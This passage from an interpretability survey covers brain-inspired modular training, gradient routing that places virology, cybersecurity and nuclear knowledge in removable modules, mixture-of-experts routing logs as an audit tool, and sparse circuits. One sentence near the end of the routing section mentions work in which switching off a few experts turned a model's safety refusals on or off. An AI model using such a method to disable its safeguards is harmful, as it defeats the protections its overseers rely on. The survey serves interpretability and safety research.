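In 2023, Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced *Brain-Inspired Modular Training*, which gives every unit a position, as if the network were laid out on a sheet, and penalises long connections more than short ones. Periodically, it also lets units in the same layer swap places if that lowers the total penalty. Units that work together therefore tend to move closer to each other, without anyone having to choose the clusters.

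Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, adapted the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act from rewards. They charge each weight $w$ according to its length $d$:

$$\text{cost} = \log\big((d - d_s)\,|w| + 1\big)$$

The constant $d_s$ adjusts how much length matters. When $d - d_s$ is 1, two weights of size 1 have a combined penalty of 1.39, while a single weight of size 2 has a penalty of only 1.10, so the formula favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. When $d - d_s$ is 3, a single weight of size 1 also has a penalty of 1.39, so one long connection can be penalised as much as two short ones.

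Soligo and colleagues trained networks to play three small grid games. In one, the player had to reach the right key. In the other two, one on a flat grid and one in three dimensions, it had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. The network received the positions of the objects and chose a direction to move. The researchers gradually increased the penalty during training, pruned the weakest weights, and then trained the network further without the penalty.

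Separate modules formed for the different axes of movement. The inputs and outputs also changed places, so that horizontal positions lay near the left and right moves, and vertical positions near the up and down moves. The clearest modules required both the penalty and the swapping. Because the inputs and outputs are named, someone can guess a module's function from the diagram. The researchers checked such guesses by changing weights and watching how the player moved.

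In the key game, both modules kept using the input that identified the right key, however strong the penalty, because each needed it. In the obstacle games, a strong penalty separated the modules completely, but the networks also relied increasingly on the goal's position and less on the obstacles. The penalty had therefore changed what these networks computed as well as how their parts were arranged.

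Since the modules form during training, someone still has to find them afterwards. A standard method for finding communities in graphs often divided the modules wrongly. Soligo and colleagues extended the method to also take into account which units are active together.

### Making mixtures noisy

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, produced modules without giving units clusters or positions. They added random noise to each unit during training, with a variance that depends on the unit's activity $h$:

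$$\text{variance of the noise} \propto |h|^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, all units are equally noisy. With $\alpha = 1$ or 2, noise increases with a unit's activity, as it tends to in real nerve cells.

Suppose a network must output two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, unchanged. It can hold each number in its own unit, or it can hold their sum and difference, like the two units that held $a + b$ and $a - b$, and separate the numbers later. Let the numbers be 1 and 10, and let the noise in each unit have a standard deviation of one tenth of the unit's value. With separate units, the outputs have noise of 0.1 and 1. With mixed units, both outputs have noise of about 0.71. The first output is about seven times as noisy because $x_2$, which it does not depend on, increases the noise in both mixed units.

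However, the second output has become less noisy, and the total squared error is 1.01 in both cases, so separation brings no overall gain in this linear example. Qian and colleagues also found no modules in a linear network trained with this kind of noise. Modules appeared when they used a variant of ReLU, and they think the non-linearity and the constants added to each unit's input are probably both essential.

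In their main experiment, a network with four inputs and four outputs had to learn a different curve for each pair. Ordinary training mixed the inputs and separated them again later. So did training with $\alpha = 0$, which has the same effect as a standard penalty on large weights. With $\alpha = 1$ or 2, the network divided into four channels. The researchers could replace the noise with a penalty that multiplies each squared weight by the activity of the unit it comes from:

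$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WA}} = \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\, |h_j|^{\alpha}$$

This version also found modules when the task required some mixing. If two inputs had to be combined before the curves were applied, the network combined them in its first layer and kept four channels from then on. If two results had to be combined at the end, the network combined them only in its last layer. A penalty that only favoured few connections made the network sparse but not modular. Networks with tanh units divided into modules less clearly. Similarly, Saha and colleagues found that modules in tanh networks did not line up with units.

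The main obstacle is the amount of data. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, a network needs examples that lie close together, and the number of examples needed to fill the space grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If one curve takes ten examples, four independent curves take at least 10,000 by this reasoning, and eight take at least 100 million. In tests with different numbers of curves, the amount of data at which modules appeared grew exponentially. A designer who knew the division in advance could build it into the network and avoid needing so much data.

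Even wired-in modules do not always learn the intended functions, because the training data may not determine what they compute. In another experiment, Qian and colleagues gave each of two inputs its own module and trained the network on a bell-shaped function of both, using only inputs with the same sign. Usually each module learned to square its input, and the network also worked when the signs differed. In two or three runs out of 20, the modules output minus the square for negative inputs. A later layer ignored the sign of the total, so the network still got every training example right, but when the signs differed, the two squares partly cancelled and the network gave the wrong answer.

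### Letting groups compete for examples

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, control which modules are used and do not penalise the weights between them. Their method, Sparse Competitive Modules, divides a layer into blocks and measures how active each block is on a given image. The most active block passes on its values, and the network sets the other blocks' values to zero.

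Without further pressure, one block might win every time. Rossigneux and Haroun therefore convert the activity levels into probabilities $q(x)$ and add a penalty based on entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{route}} = \text{average of } H\big(q(x)\big) - H\big(\text{average of } q(x)\big)$$

With four modules, three extreme cases give the following values:

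| Use of the modules | Average entropy per image | Entropy of average use | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image uses the same module | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every image uses all four equally | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Each image uses one module, and all four are equally common | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |

Only the last arrangement lowers the loss. The penalty does not use the names of the image classes, so it does not specify how the network should divide them.

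They compared three versions of a small network on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs from 100 classes. For each version they measured how much the most active module reveals about the class, on a scale that runs to 1.39 for four modules:

| Training | Accuracy | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 |
| With the clusterability penalty | 57.7% | 0.049 |
| With Sparse Competitive Modules | 57.8% | 0.649 |

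The modules also partly matched categories that people use. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. When the researchers trained new networks with 8 or 16 modules, many modules handled a subset of the classes that a single module had handled before.

Ablation gives weaker support. Removing a module from the second of three fully connected layers lowered accuracy by 22 points on the classes that mostly used it and by 11 points on the rest. Removing equal blocks from the ordinary network produced almost the same gap, 10 points (32 against 22), so the 11-point gap is weak evidence of specialisation. The difference between the networks was clearer in the third layer, where the gap was 18 points for the competitive modules and 7 for the ordinary blocks. In both layers, removing a module also lowered accuracy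 on classes that mostly used other modules, so the separation was only partial.

Training with one active module at a time was essential. Rossigneux and Haroun trained a comparison network with the same penalty but kept all modules active. The most active module still revealed a good deal about the class, but did not work reliably by itself because it had learned to depend on the others.

The four kinds of penalty differ in how much they settle in advance and how far researchers have tested them:

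| Method | Where the modules are | Cost in performance | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusterability penalty | in blocks chosen before training | about one point on ImageNet-100; a weaker Gemma | Gemma, 1 billion parameters |
| Connection length | found after training | a moderate fall in success at the games | two hidden layers of 32 units |
| Activity-dependent noise | found after training | error rises as the noise gets stronger | three hidden layers, with 32 units each in the main tests |
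| Sparse Competitive Modules | in blocks of a chosen layer | about one point on ImageNet-100 | ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, two small image models |

None of these methods lets the designer choose what a module does. Even when a module's place is known beforehand, someone has to work out after training what it learned to do. To choose this in advance, the designer has to supply information about the training examples.

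### Reserving units for a task

The most direct way to put operations in known places is to give each task its own units. *GrapNet* (Li, 2026) did this with a network that learned five tasks one after another, each of which was to distinguish two kinds of clothing in tiny pictures. For every new task, the network gained 48 hidden units, connected only to that task's two outputs.

After training, Li cut all 96 of those connections for one task at a time. Accuracy on that task fell from 98.26 to 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, while accuracy on the other tasks did not change.

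This is a perfect dissociation, but it follows from the wiring. The test for each task compares only that task's two outputs, and the severed connections led only to the chosen pair. Cutting them removed the only learned route from the pictures to that pair, so accuracy on that task fell to chance. As Li acknowledges, the network did not learn the ownership, because the rule for adding units assigned it. The experiment confirms that the software deleted the right connections, but it cannot show how well a trained network's operations would stay separated by task if the wiring did not enforce the division.

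In a harder test, the network had to choose among all the kinds of clothing it had seen. Li's network was right 63.2 per cent of the time, compared with 51.1 per cent for a slightly larger ordinary network. It reached this accuracy only because the units reserved for old tasks kept learning from stored examples. When Li froze those units, accuracy was 54.5 per cent. An auditor of the unfrozen version would know which units belonged to a task, but would have to check them again after each later task. Editable connections also made training about 14 times slower. The largest version had about 125,000 trainable parameters and worked on features from a larger image network that Li did not train.

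### Choosing which weights may learn

Reserved outputs are impractical for a language model, which uses the same outputs for every subject. *Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the outputs shared and restricts learning instead. Gradient descent normally changes each weight $w_i$ in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Gradient routing multiplies this change by a mask $m_i$ that depends on the example:

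$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\, m_i\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. The example can change the weight when the mask is 1 but not when it is 0.

A simple network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, outputs $(a + b)x$. Both weights start at 0, and every virology example has $x = 1$ and a correct answer of 2. The two weights have the same gradient, so ordinary training raises them together until each is 1. Deleting $b$ then leaves an output of 1, half the correct answer. If training on virology updates only $b$, then $b$ rises to 2 while $a$ stays at 0, and deleting $b$ removes everything the network learned about virology.

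The mask can be partial. If $a$ is allowed to learn from a random half of the virology examples, it ends near 0.67 and $b$ near 1.33. Deleting $b$ then leaves about a third of the answer. In a real network, a partial mask can improve performance on the subject, but it makes the subject harder to remove.

### Modules for dangerous subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use gradient routing to build one language model that a company could offer with different knowledge to different users. A vaccine researcher might get a version that knows virology, while the public gets one without it. In each feedforward block, a large core handles general text, and a small module handles each sensitive subject. The block adds up their outputs:

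$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

$E_i$ is the core or one of the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if $E_i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module is also on and always learns, while the shared weights learn only some of the time. On general text, the shared weights learn, and sometimes a random module runs and learns too. Including a random module makes general ability less dependent on which modules are present. The other modules neither run nor learn.

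Roland and colleagues measure what each version knows with a *compute ratio*. They compare the version's prediction error on a subject with the errors that an ordinary model made during training. If the ordinary model reached the same error after 60 per cent of its training, the ratio is 0.6. A version that does as well as the fully trained ordinary model has a ratio of 1.

Their reference point is a separate model for each kind of user, trained on data without the forbidden subjects. In the smallest experiment, a 26-million-parameter model learned children's stories, with four topics assigned to modules. The example below keeps stories about alien encounters and removes those about deadlines:

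| Method | Kept topic | Removed topic | General stories, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models on filtered data | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| One model with removable modules | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

Performance on the removed topic stayed well above 0, as it did in a model trained without such stories, because a story about a deadline is mostly ordinary English, which the core has to handle anyway. The result held for each of the four topics when only its module was left on. Removing a module therefore reduced performance on its own topic and had little effect on the others.

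The more realistic experiments used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. At 800 million parameters, the modular model performed nearly the same as the separate models, both on subjects it kept and on subjects it removed. Removing a module caused errors mostly on a small number of specialised words. Gradually turning the module up from 0 to 1 restored the subject without changing general performance.

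Roland and colleagues also tried to teach the removed subjects back to the models, using about half a million tokens per subject. The modular model resisted this about as well as the models trained on filtered data. When a method had instead suppressed the subjects after ordinary training, the extra training mostly reversed the suppression.

Modules worked better than filtering when some labels were missing. When only half the training data had labels, filtering left the unlabelled half of the sensitive text in the general model's training data, and the ratio on removed subjects rose to 0.85, compared with 0.60 for modules. On unlabelled text, every part of the modular model runs and learns. Roland and colleagues suggest that once a module specialises in virology, it absorbs most of what the model learns from further virology text, even if that text is unlabelled. They have not yet tested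 this explanation directly.

From 50 million parameters up to 5 billion, the largest size trained, removal became more effective as the models grew, with both filtering and modules. The evidence is weaker at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, because Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at those sizes. The largest modular model also did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept, which they attribute to its training settings.

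Training takes no more computation than training one ordinary model, whereas training five filtered models takes five times as much. The active feedforward layers are at most 10 per cent larger. General performance drops slightly, most visibly in the small story models, where the ratio was around 0.88 in a test with up to 20 removable topics.

Roland and colleagues also obtained this result without gradient routing, by training a core on general text, freezing it, and training a small set of additional weights for each subject. Used one at a time, these add-ons performed about as well as the gradient-routed modules, but they usually interfered with each other when several were on together. The gradient-routed modules could all run together, although they had never all been on at once during training. Neither method has been tested through the later stages of training that turn a language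 model into an assistant.

In these models, the labels determine each module's place and subject, but not a specific operation such as "add these numbers". The virology module contains whatever helped to predict virology text and was not already in the core, which could include vocabulary, facts or methods of reasoning. Its internal calculations are as hard to read as those of any other trained network. The selection of modules is easy to follow because no trained component is involved. The text's label selects them during training, and the operator selects them afterwards.

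## Does the routing in mixture-of-experts models show which operation runs and why?

In the models of Roland and colleagues, an operator decides which modules run. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a trained component called the *router* selects a few modules, called experts, for every token. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that by early 2026 all ten top-ranked language models with a published architecture used this design. Developers adopt it to save computation, because a model can have many weights but use only a fraction of them on each token. As a side effect, many leading language models now contain a separate mechanism for selecting operations, and anyone who runs such a model can record every selection.

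### How a router chooses

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a transformer's feedforward block with several such blocks side by side. Mixtral, which Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) described in *Mixtral of Experts*, has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them on each token. The router holds one row of weights $w_i$ for each expert. It multiplies the token's current vector $x$ by each row to get a score, and the $k$ experts with the highest scores run. The layer weights their outputs and adds the total to the residual stream:

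$$s_i = w_i \cdot x, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i\, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} e^{s_j}}$$

Models differ in how they calculate the weights $g_i$, and some add shared experts that run on every token.

Take a layer with four experts, two of which run, and a token with the vector $x = (2, 1, 5)$:

| Expert | Router weights | Score | Share of the output |
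|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.73 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.27 |
| C | (0, −1, 0) | −1 | does not run |
| D | (−1, 0, 0) | −2 | does not run |

If the second number were −1 instead of 1, C would replace B. Changing the third number from 5 to −5 would not change the choice, because every row of the router gives that number zero weight. The output could still change completely, since A and B use all three numbers.

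The vector is the data, the experts are the operations, and the router is the control. The gait generator also used a separate layer to select the operation, but its unselected operations still ran and the network suppressed their results.

The resemblance is incomplete. Attention layers process every token and belong to no expert. Several experts run at once, so a log records a weighted blend of experts, whereas the Turing machine's table had a single row. A standard router's only input is the data vector that the experts read and write, so whatever one expert writes can affect the next router's choice. The controller in the Neural Harvard Computer received control signals but never the data.

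Ye and colleagues found a way to separate the two again, at least on paper. Because the scores are linear, one can split any vector exactly into a part that the router can read and a perpendicular part that it cannot:

$$x = x_{\text{visible}} + x_{\text{blind}}$$

In the example, the visible part is (2, 1, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 5). A router with 32 experts can read at most 32 directions out of thousands. In six models, the visible part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99 per cent of the time, but the next layer's only about 35 per cent of the time. The blind part predicted the next layer's top expert 65 to 75 per cent of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that experts turn the content of one layer into the control signal of the next.

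They call the visible part "control" and the blind part "content", but the experts process both, so the visible part is also data. Probes can mislead anyone who uses them to look for control, because the blind part predicted even the current layer's expert about 67 per cent of the time, although it has no influence on that choice.

### Why a visible choice is not yet an explanation

A layer that runs two of its eight experts for each token can choose from 28 pairs. Two such layers allow 784 combinations, and ten allow about 296 trillion. The open model gpt-oss-20b runs four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, which allows 35,960 sets per layer and about $2^{363}$ combinations for a single token. Models use some sets much more than others, and Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, put the information in one token's choices at no more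 than 206 bits. But $2^{206}$ is still far too many cases to list.

If each expert had one job that a person could describe, an auditor of Mixtral would need only eight descriptions per layer, and could tell from a log entry such as "experts 3 and 7" what the model did. Whether routing explains anything therefore depends on what the experts specialise in, and researchers disagree about that.

### Subjects, tokens or neither

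Findings differ on whether experts specialise in broad subjects, such as law or biology. Developers of several open models, including OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, have reported that texts from different fields use noticeably different sets of experts. Mixtral's developers found no obvious pattern by topic, and routing seemed to follow syntax more closely. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) repeated that analysis on gpt-oss-20b with text from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal documents and code. A few experts strongly favoured one source, but most received text from each source roughly in proportion to its share of the whole.

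The busiest experts may not specialise in subjects. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, gave three models exam questions from nine subject areas and looked for experts that ranked near the top in almost every area. Each layer had a small group of these experts, which they call a standing committee. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts received 70.5 per cent of the total weight. Blocking the committee in a single layer cut the share of correct answers from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, and the model often gave no answer.

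It is hard to say how special these committees are. The researchers acknowledge that they did not block random or equally busy experts for comparison. Removing most of a layer's usual output might do similar damage whichever experts produced it. They also generally recorded the routing at the last token of each question. If all the questions end with the same wording, as multiple-choice prompts usually do, some of the overlap between subjects comes from that wording.

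Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain why subjects matter in some tests and not in others. Since the router is linear, tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. Texts about one subject tend to have similar vectors, so they tend to use similar experts. But tokens with very different vectors can also use the same experts. For example, (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5) are far apart, but both go to experts A and B. Explaining why a model uses certain experts is therefore at least as hard as explaining its vectors.

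They tested this with solutions by 60 models to 30 competition mathematics problems. They ran the solutions through three mixture-of-experts models and compared which experts each one used most. Two solutions to the same problem by different models shared only about 60 per cent of these experts, which was no more than the overlap between solutions to different problems by the same model. The way a solution was written affected routing about as much as the problem it solved.

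### Experts as specialists in small tasks

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts specialise in tasks much narrower than a subject. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and another continues chemical names after endings such as "-amine". An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B handles the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

Their first experiment compared the units inside experts with those in ordinary ("dense") feedforward blocks. Across 12 models, they trained simple classifiers to detect each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX and code, from $k$ units, with $k$ from 1 to 64. If one unit is enough, the network has a unit more or less dedicated to the concept. Experts often did nearly as well with one unit as with many, whereas dense blocks needed more. OLMoE, which uses about a billion parameters per token,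 did better than a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many. Models that ran a smaller share of their experts did better still.

However, the comparison favours experts. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any layer or expert, which gave them 1,024 experts to choose from in OLMoE but only one block per layer in a dense model. They also tested each expert only on tokens routed to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. If 90 per cent of those tokens are examples of the concept, a classifier that labels every token as an example gets an F1 score of 0.95. Having more experts to choose from may also explain part of the trend towards sparser models, since Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144.

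Next, they had a language model describe hundreds of experts. For each expert, they ranked passages by the size of what it adds to the residual stream, $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$, because a selected expert's output may be close to zero. They gave the language model the top 20 passages and the words that the expert made more likely, and it generated a one-sentence description. A second language model then used the description to distinguish ten passages on which the expert was active from ten on which other experts were active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8.

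The last test checked whether experts affect the output as their descriptions predict. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, a language model used the description to write sentences with a trigger that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should then promote. The researchers checked these sentences by hand. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the second "the" should activate an expert for idioms, which should promote "room". The researchers ranked all 64 experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the target word. In most cases, the chosen expert ranked first or at least in the top eight.

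Herbst and colleagues call this causal evidence, but they did not remove any experts. They calculated each expert's approximate direct contribution, which omits any effect that passes through later layers. A place in the top eight also means little because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any selected expert that helps the target word at all will usually be there. On sentences written for other experts, the chosen expert did not run in 80 per cent of cases, compared with an expected 87.5 per cent for an expert picked at random. The test does support the claim that the descriptions predict when an expert will run, because the same experts ran consistently on their own sentences.

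### Experts with several unrelated jobs

Lasy and colleagues also reject the idea that experts specialise in broad subjects, but they doubt that one narrow task can describe an expert. Text contains far more kinds of pattern than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle many. They propose that the patterns an expert handles are mostly unrelated, and call this *superposed specialisation*. Patterns that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, much as French and dogs could share a unit. Training may add to the effect, because it usually penalises uneven use of experts to prevent the collapse that Mittal and colleagues saw in small modular networks. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router can avoid the penalty only by spreading each subject over many experts.

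To find the patterns, RouterInterp uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separately trained network that rewrites a vector as a short list of active features from a very long catalogue. The catalogue for gpt-oss-20b has 131,072 entries. The method then estimates how much each feature contributes to an expert's *margin*, the distance between its score and the score it has to beat:

$$m_i = s_i - \tau_i$$

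Here $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. In the four-expert example, B has a margin of 1 − (−1) = 2, and C has a margin of −1 − 1 = −2. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues keep the 45 features that most raise its margin specifically on the tokens it receives. A language model writes a description after comparing passages where a feature is active and the expert runs with passages where the same feature is active but the expert does not run.

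The description of Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b covers bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. To measure how mixed experts are in general, Lasy and colleagues sorted feature descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's top 20 features fell into 11.3 groups on average in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE. Random features would fall into about 16.6. They predicted that a single-subject expert's features would fall into exactly one group. That is too strict, since an expert in medicine could easily span several, but the measured averages are still closer to the random figure than to one.

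A language model then used each description to predict whether the expert ran on new passages. Only 15 of every 100 passages were positive, which is close to how often an expert really runs:

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Descriptions by Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
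| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Herbst and colleagues' own scores of 0.8 or more come from an easier test. Half of their passages were positive, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67, and the positive passages were those on which the expert was most active. Herbst and colleagues also describe what an expert does when it contributes most, while Lasy and colleagues describe all the occasions on which it runs. An expert could close LaTeX brackets when it is most active and also receive many tokens unrelated to LaTeX. Lasy and colleagues' description matters more to an auditor reading a log, because the log lists every occasion on which the expert runs.

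A score of 0.49 is too low to rely on, because more than half of the passages that the descriptions picked out on gpt-oss-20b did not use the expert. Nobody can yet describe the router's rule accurately in words, even though the router is simple and anyone with the weights can compute its choice exactly.

Particular behaviours can still depend on a few experts. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which switching off a small set of experts reliably turned a model's safety refusals on or off. They point out that an expert shown to take part in a behaviour in this way may also do many other things.

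### Following a token through several layers

If one expert mixes unrelated jobs, the sequence of experts a token passes through may be easier to interpret. Ye and colleagues recorded each token's top expert in nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens whose top experts matched in all nine. One group contained English and Chinese words for exhibitions, and another contained "overseas" and two Chinese equivalents. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon's path depended on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code.

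The groups are tidy partly because they are narrow. Nine choices among 32 experts allow 35 trillion paths, and Ye and colleagues sampled about 10 million tokens, so tokens that agree on all nine choices are likely to be similar anyway. A better test compared the two parts of the vector using the same number of clusters for each. Ten tokens sampled from a cluster included 4.3 different ones on average when the clusters were based on the visible part, compared with 1.1 for the blind part. Routing in these layers therefore groups different words by their role, not just by their spelling. But an auditor cannot read trillions of paths, and nobody has yet tested whether changing a token's path changes the model's behaviour as the path's meaning would suggest.

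### Models built to have readable experts

Two designs from 2025 were meant to make experts readable from the start. MoE-X treats all the experts together as one very wide, sparse feedforward block and encourages sparse activity inside each expert. Monet builds the idea behind sparse autoencoders into training and uses many more experts, so that each can cover less. Lasy and colleagues accept that routing becomes easier to interpret with very many experts, but note that such models need more experts than is efficient or usual.

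Later designs concentrate on the router. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2025) gives each expert an anchor vector and chooses the experts whose anchors are closest in direction to the token's vector. In small models, this was almost as accurate as ordinary routing, and the experts were no more specialised. Ternovtsii and Bilak argue that the choices are nevertheless easier to inspect, because each score is a similarity. The gain seems slight, because an ordinary router also compares the token with one vector per expert, and in both designs researchers still have to find out what a learned vector stands for.

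*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) goes further by shrinking the experts until each can write along only one direction, so that researchers can look up the words an expert promotes. Even so, only 15 per cent of the experts specialised in a single recognisable topic, such as time, places or money. Steering the model through its experts worked about as well with an ordinary router as with the geometric one.

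### What a routing log would tell an auditor

A log of routing decisions records exactly which experts processed each token in each layer and with what weights, without the kind of estimate that Bushnaq and colleagues' second network makes. An expert missing from a token's entry did not process that token in that layer. It may still have influenced the result, because it could have processed an earlier token and attention could have carried its output forward.

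The routing log has to cover the model's answer as well as the prompt. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts in its later layers for a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The choice of experts diverged only once the model began to answer the question. Keeping just 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers hardly affected the model's predictions on prompts, but clearly worsened them on answers. An auditor who had logged only prompts might have judged the other 20 experts unimportant.

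Even a full routing log does not record what an expert computed, how large its output was, or what the unselected experts would have done. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) points out that unselected experts contribute nothing to the layer's output, so an auditor who suspects a poor choice has to rerun the model with a different selection.

An ordinary log also doesn't show why the router chose an expert. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, add a record of some of the reasons. Their routers read a second, smaller vector that the experts never receive. Each layer adds to this vector, so its effect on any later choice is an exact sum of contributions from the earlier layers. For example, if three layers contributed 0.9, −0.2 and 0.5 to the preference for expert 4 over expert 7, the vector favours expert 4 by 1.2. But the router also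 reads the ordinary vector, and if that favours expert 7 by 1.5, the router chooses expert 7 even though every entry in the record is correct.

In two models with 1.4 billion parameters each, ignoring the second vector changed the selected pair of experts in 88 per cent of decisions in one model and 70 per cent in the other, so the routers depended on it. Javat and Kazakov describe the record as exact for this pathway, but not as a complete explanation of routing. It traces a preference to a layer but does not show what that layer detected.

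Routing logs can also reveal a user's text. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a decoder to reconstruct text using only the expert choices of gpt-oss-20b. On passages of 32 tokens, it recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens exactly. Ye and colleagues found that routing depends little on the identity of the word in the middle layers, but more in the first and last layers. The two results are compatible because the decoder used all 24 layers. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting routing logs as carefully as the text itself, which would mean that a company could not hand them to an outside auditor as harmless technical data.

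## Are networks with few connections easier to read?

Each expert in a mixture-of-experts model is still densely connected inside. A *weight-sparse* transformer has far fewer connections because most of its weights are always zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models at OpenAI to see whether the remaining connections would form circuits a person could follow.

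### Training with most weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. Training begins with every weight in use. After each step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, and it keeps fewer and fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand ends up nonzero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because each step updates all the weights before the program selects the largest.

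Suppose a unit has 2,048 possible inputs from the layer before it, and each comes from a unit that also has 2,048 possible inputs. In a dense network, about 4 million paths lead back through the two layers. If only one weight in a hundred is nonzero, each unit has about 20 inputs and there are about 400 paths.

Sparsity should also affect how the model stores features. A unit needs ten connections to read a feature spread over ten numbers, but only one to read a feature held in a single number, so when connections are scarce, training favours storing features in fewer numbers. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* adds that weight sparsity has the advantage of ruling out interference weights, like those that Turner and colleagues found between features that never occur together.

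### Cutting a model down to a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to close a list with one bracket or two.

For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. The nodes of a circuit are single units, single numbers inside an attention head, and single places where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between them. Every node $i$ gets a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if the search fixes it at its average value over the training text. With the model's weights frozen, the search adjusts the switches to minimise

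$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(m) + \alpha \sum_i m_i$$

The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of roughly 86 per cent.

At any given task loss, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits the same search found in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. Fixing the circuit's nodes at their averages while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance. The circuits therefore did well on both tests that Barez and colleagues describe, one of which removes the supposed mechanism and the other everything else.

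### A circuit that closes quotation marks

The simplest published circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on one attention head, which computes a query, a key and a value at each position. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions, and outputs a weighted average of the values. If each is a single number, and leaving out a constant scaling factor,

$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q k_i}}$$

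As an illustration of how this copies a quotation mark, suppose the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at three other tokens. The opening mark then gets 98 per cent of the weight. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other values are 0, the head outputs 0.98 or −0.98.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the same circuit in plainer terms. Its parts are as follows:

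| Part | What it does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers in the residual stream | one marks a single quotation mark, the other a double one | data |
| Quote detector, a unit in the first feedforward block | is positive for either mark | operation |
| Quote classifier, a unit in the same block | is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one | operation |
| Query and key of a later attention head | give most of the weight to the opening mark | selection |
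| Value of the same head | carries the classifier's result to the last position | operation |
| Output weights | favour the matching closing mark | operation |

The detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value. This selection determines only where the head reads from, so it is narrower than control in a Turing machine, which selects the operation to run. The query is almost constant, so the head attends to quotation marks whether or not a string is about to end. The task's prompts always stop where a string should close, so the circuit does not show how the model recognises that point.

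The two units and the head's query, key and value have 41 connections to the rest of the model. This circuit uses 9 of them, and the others serve other purposes. Some of the nodes, but not all, have the same meaning throughout the training text.

### Predicting the model's mistakes

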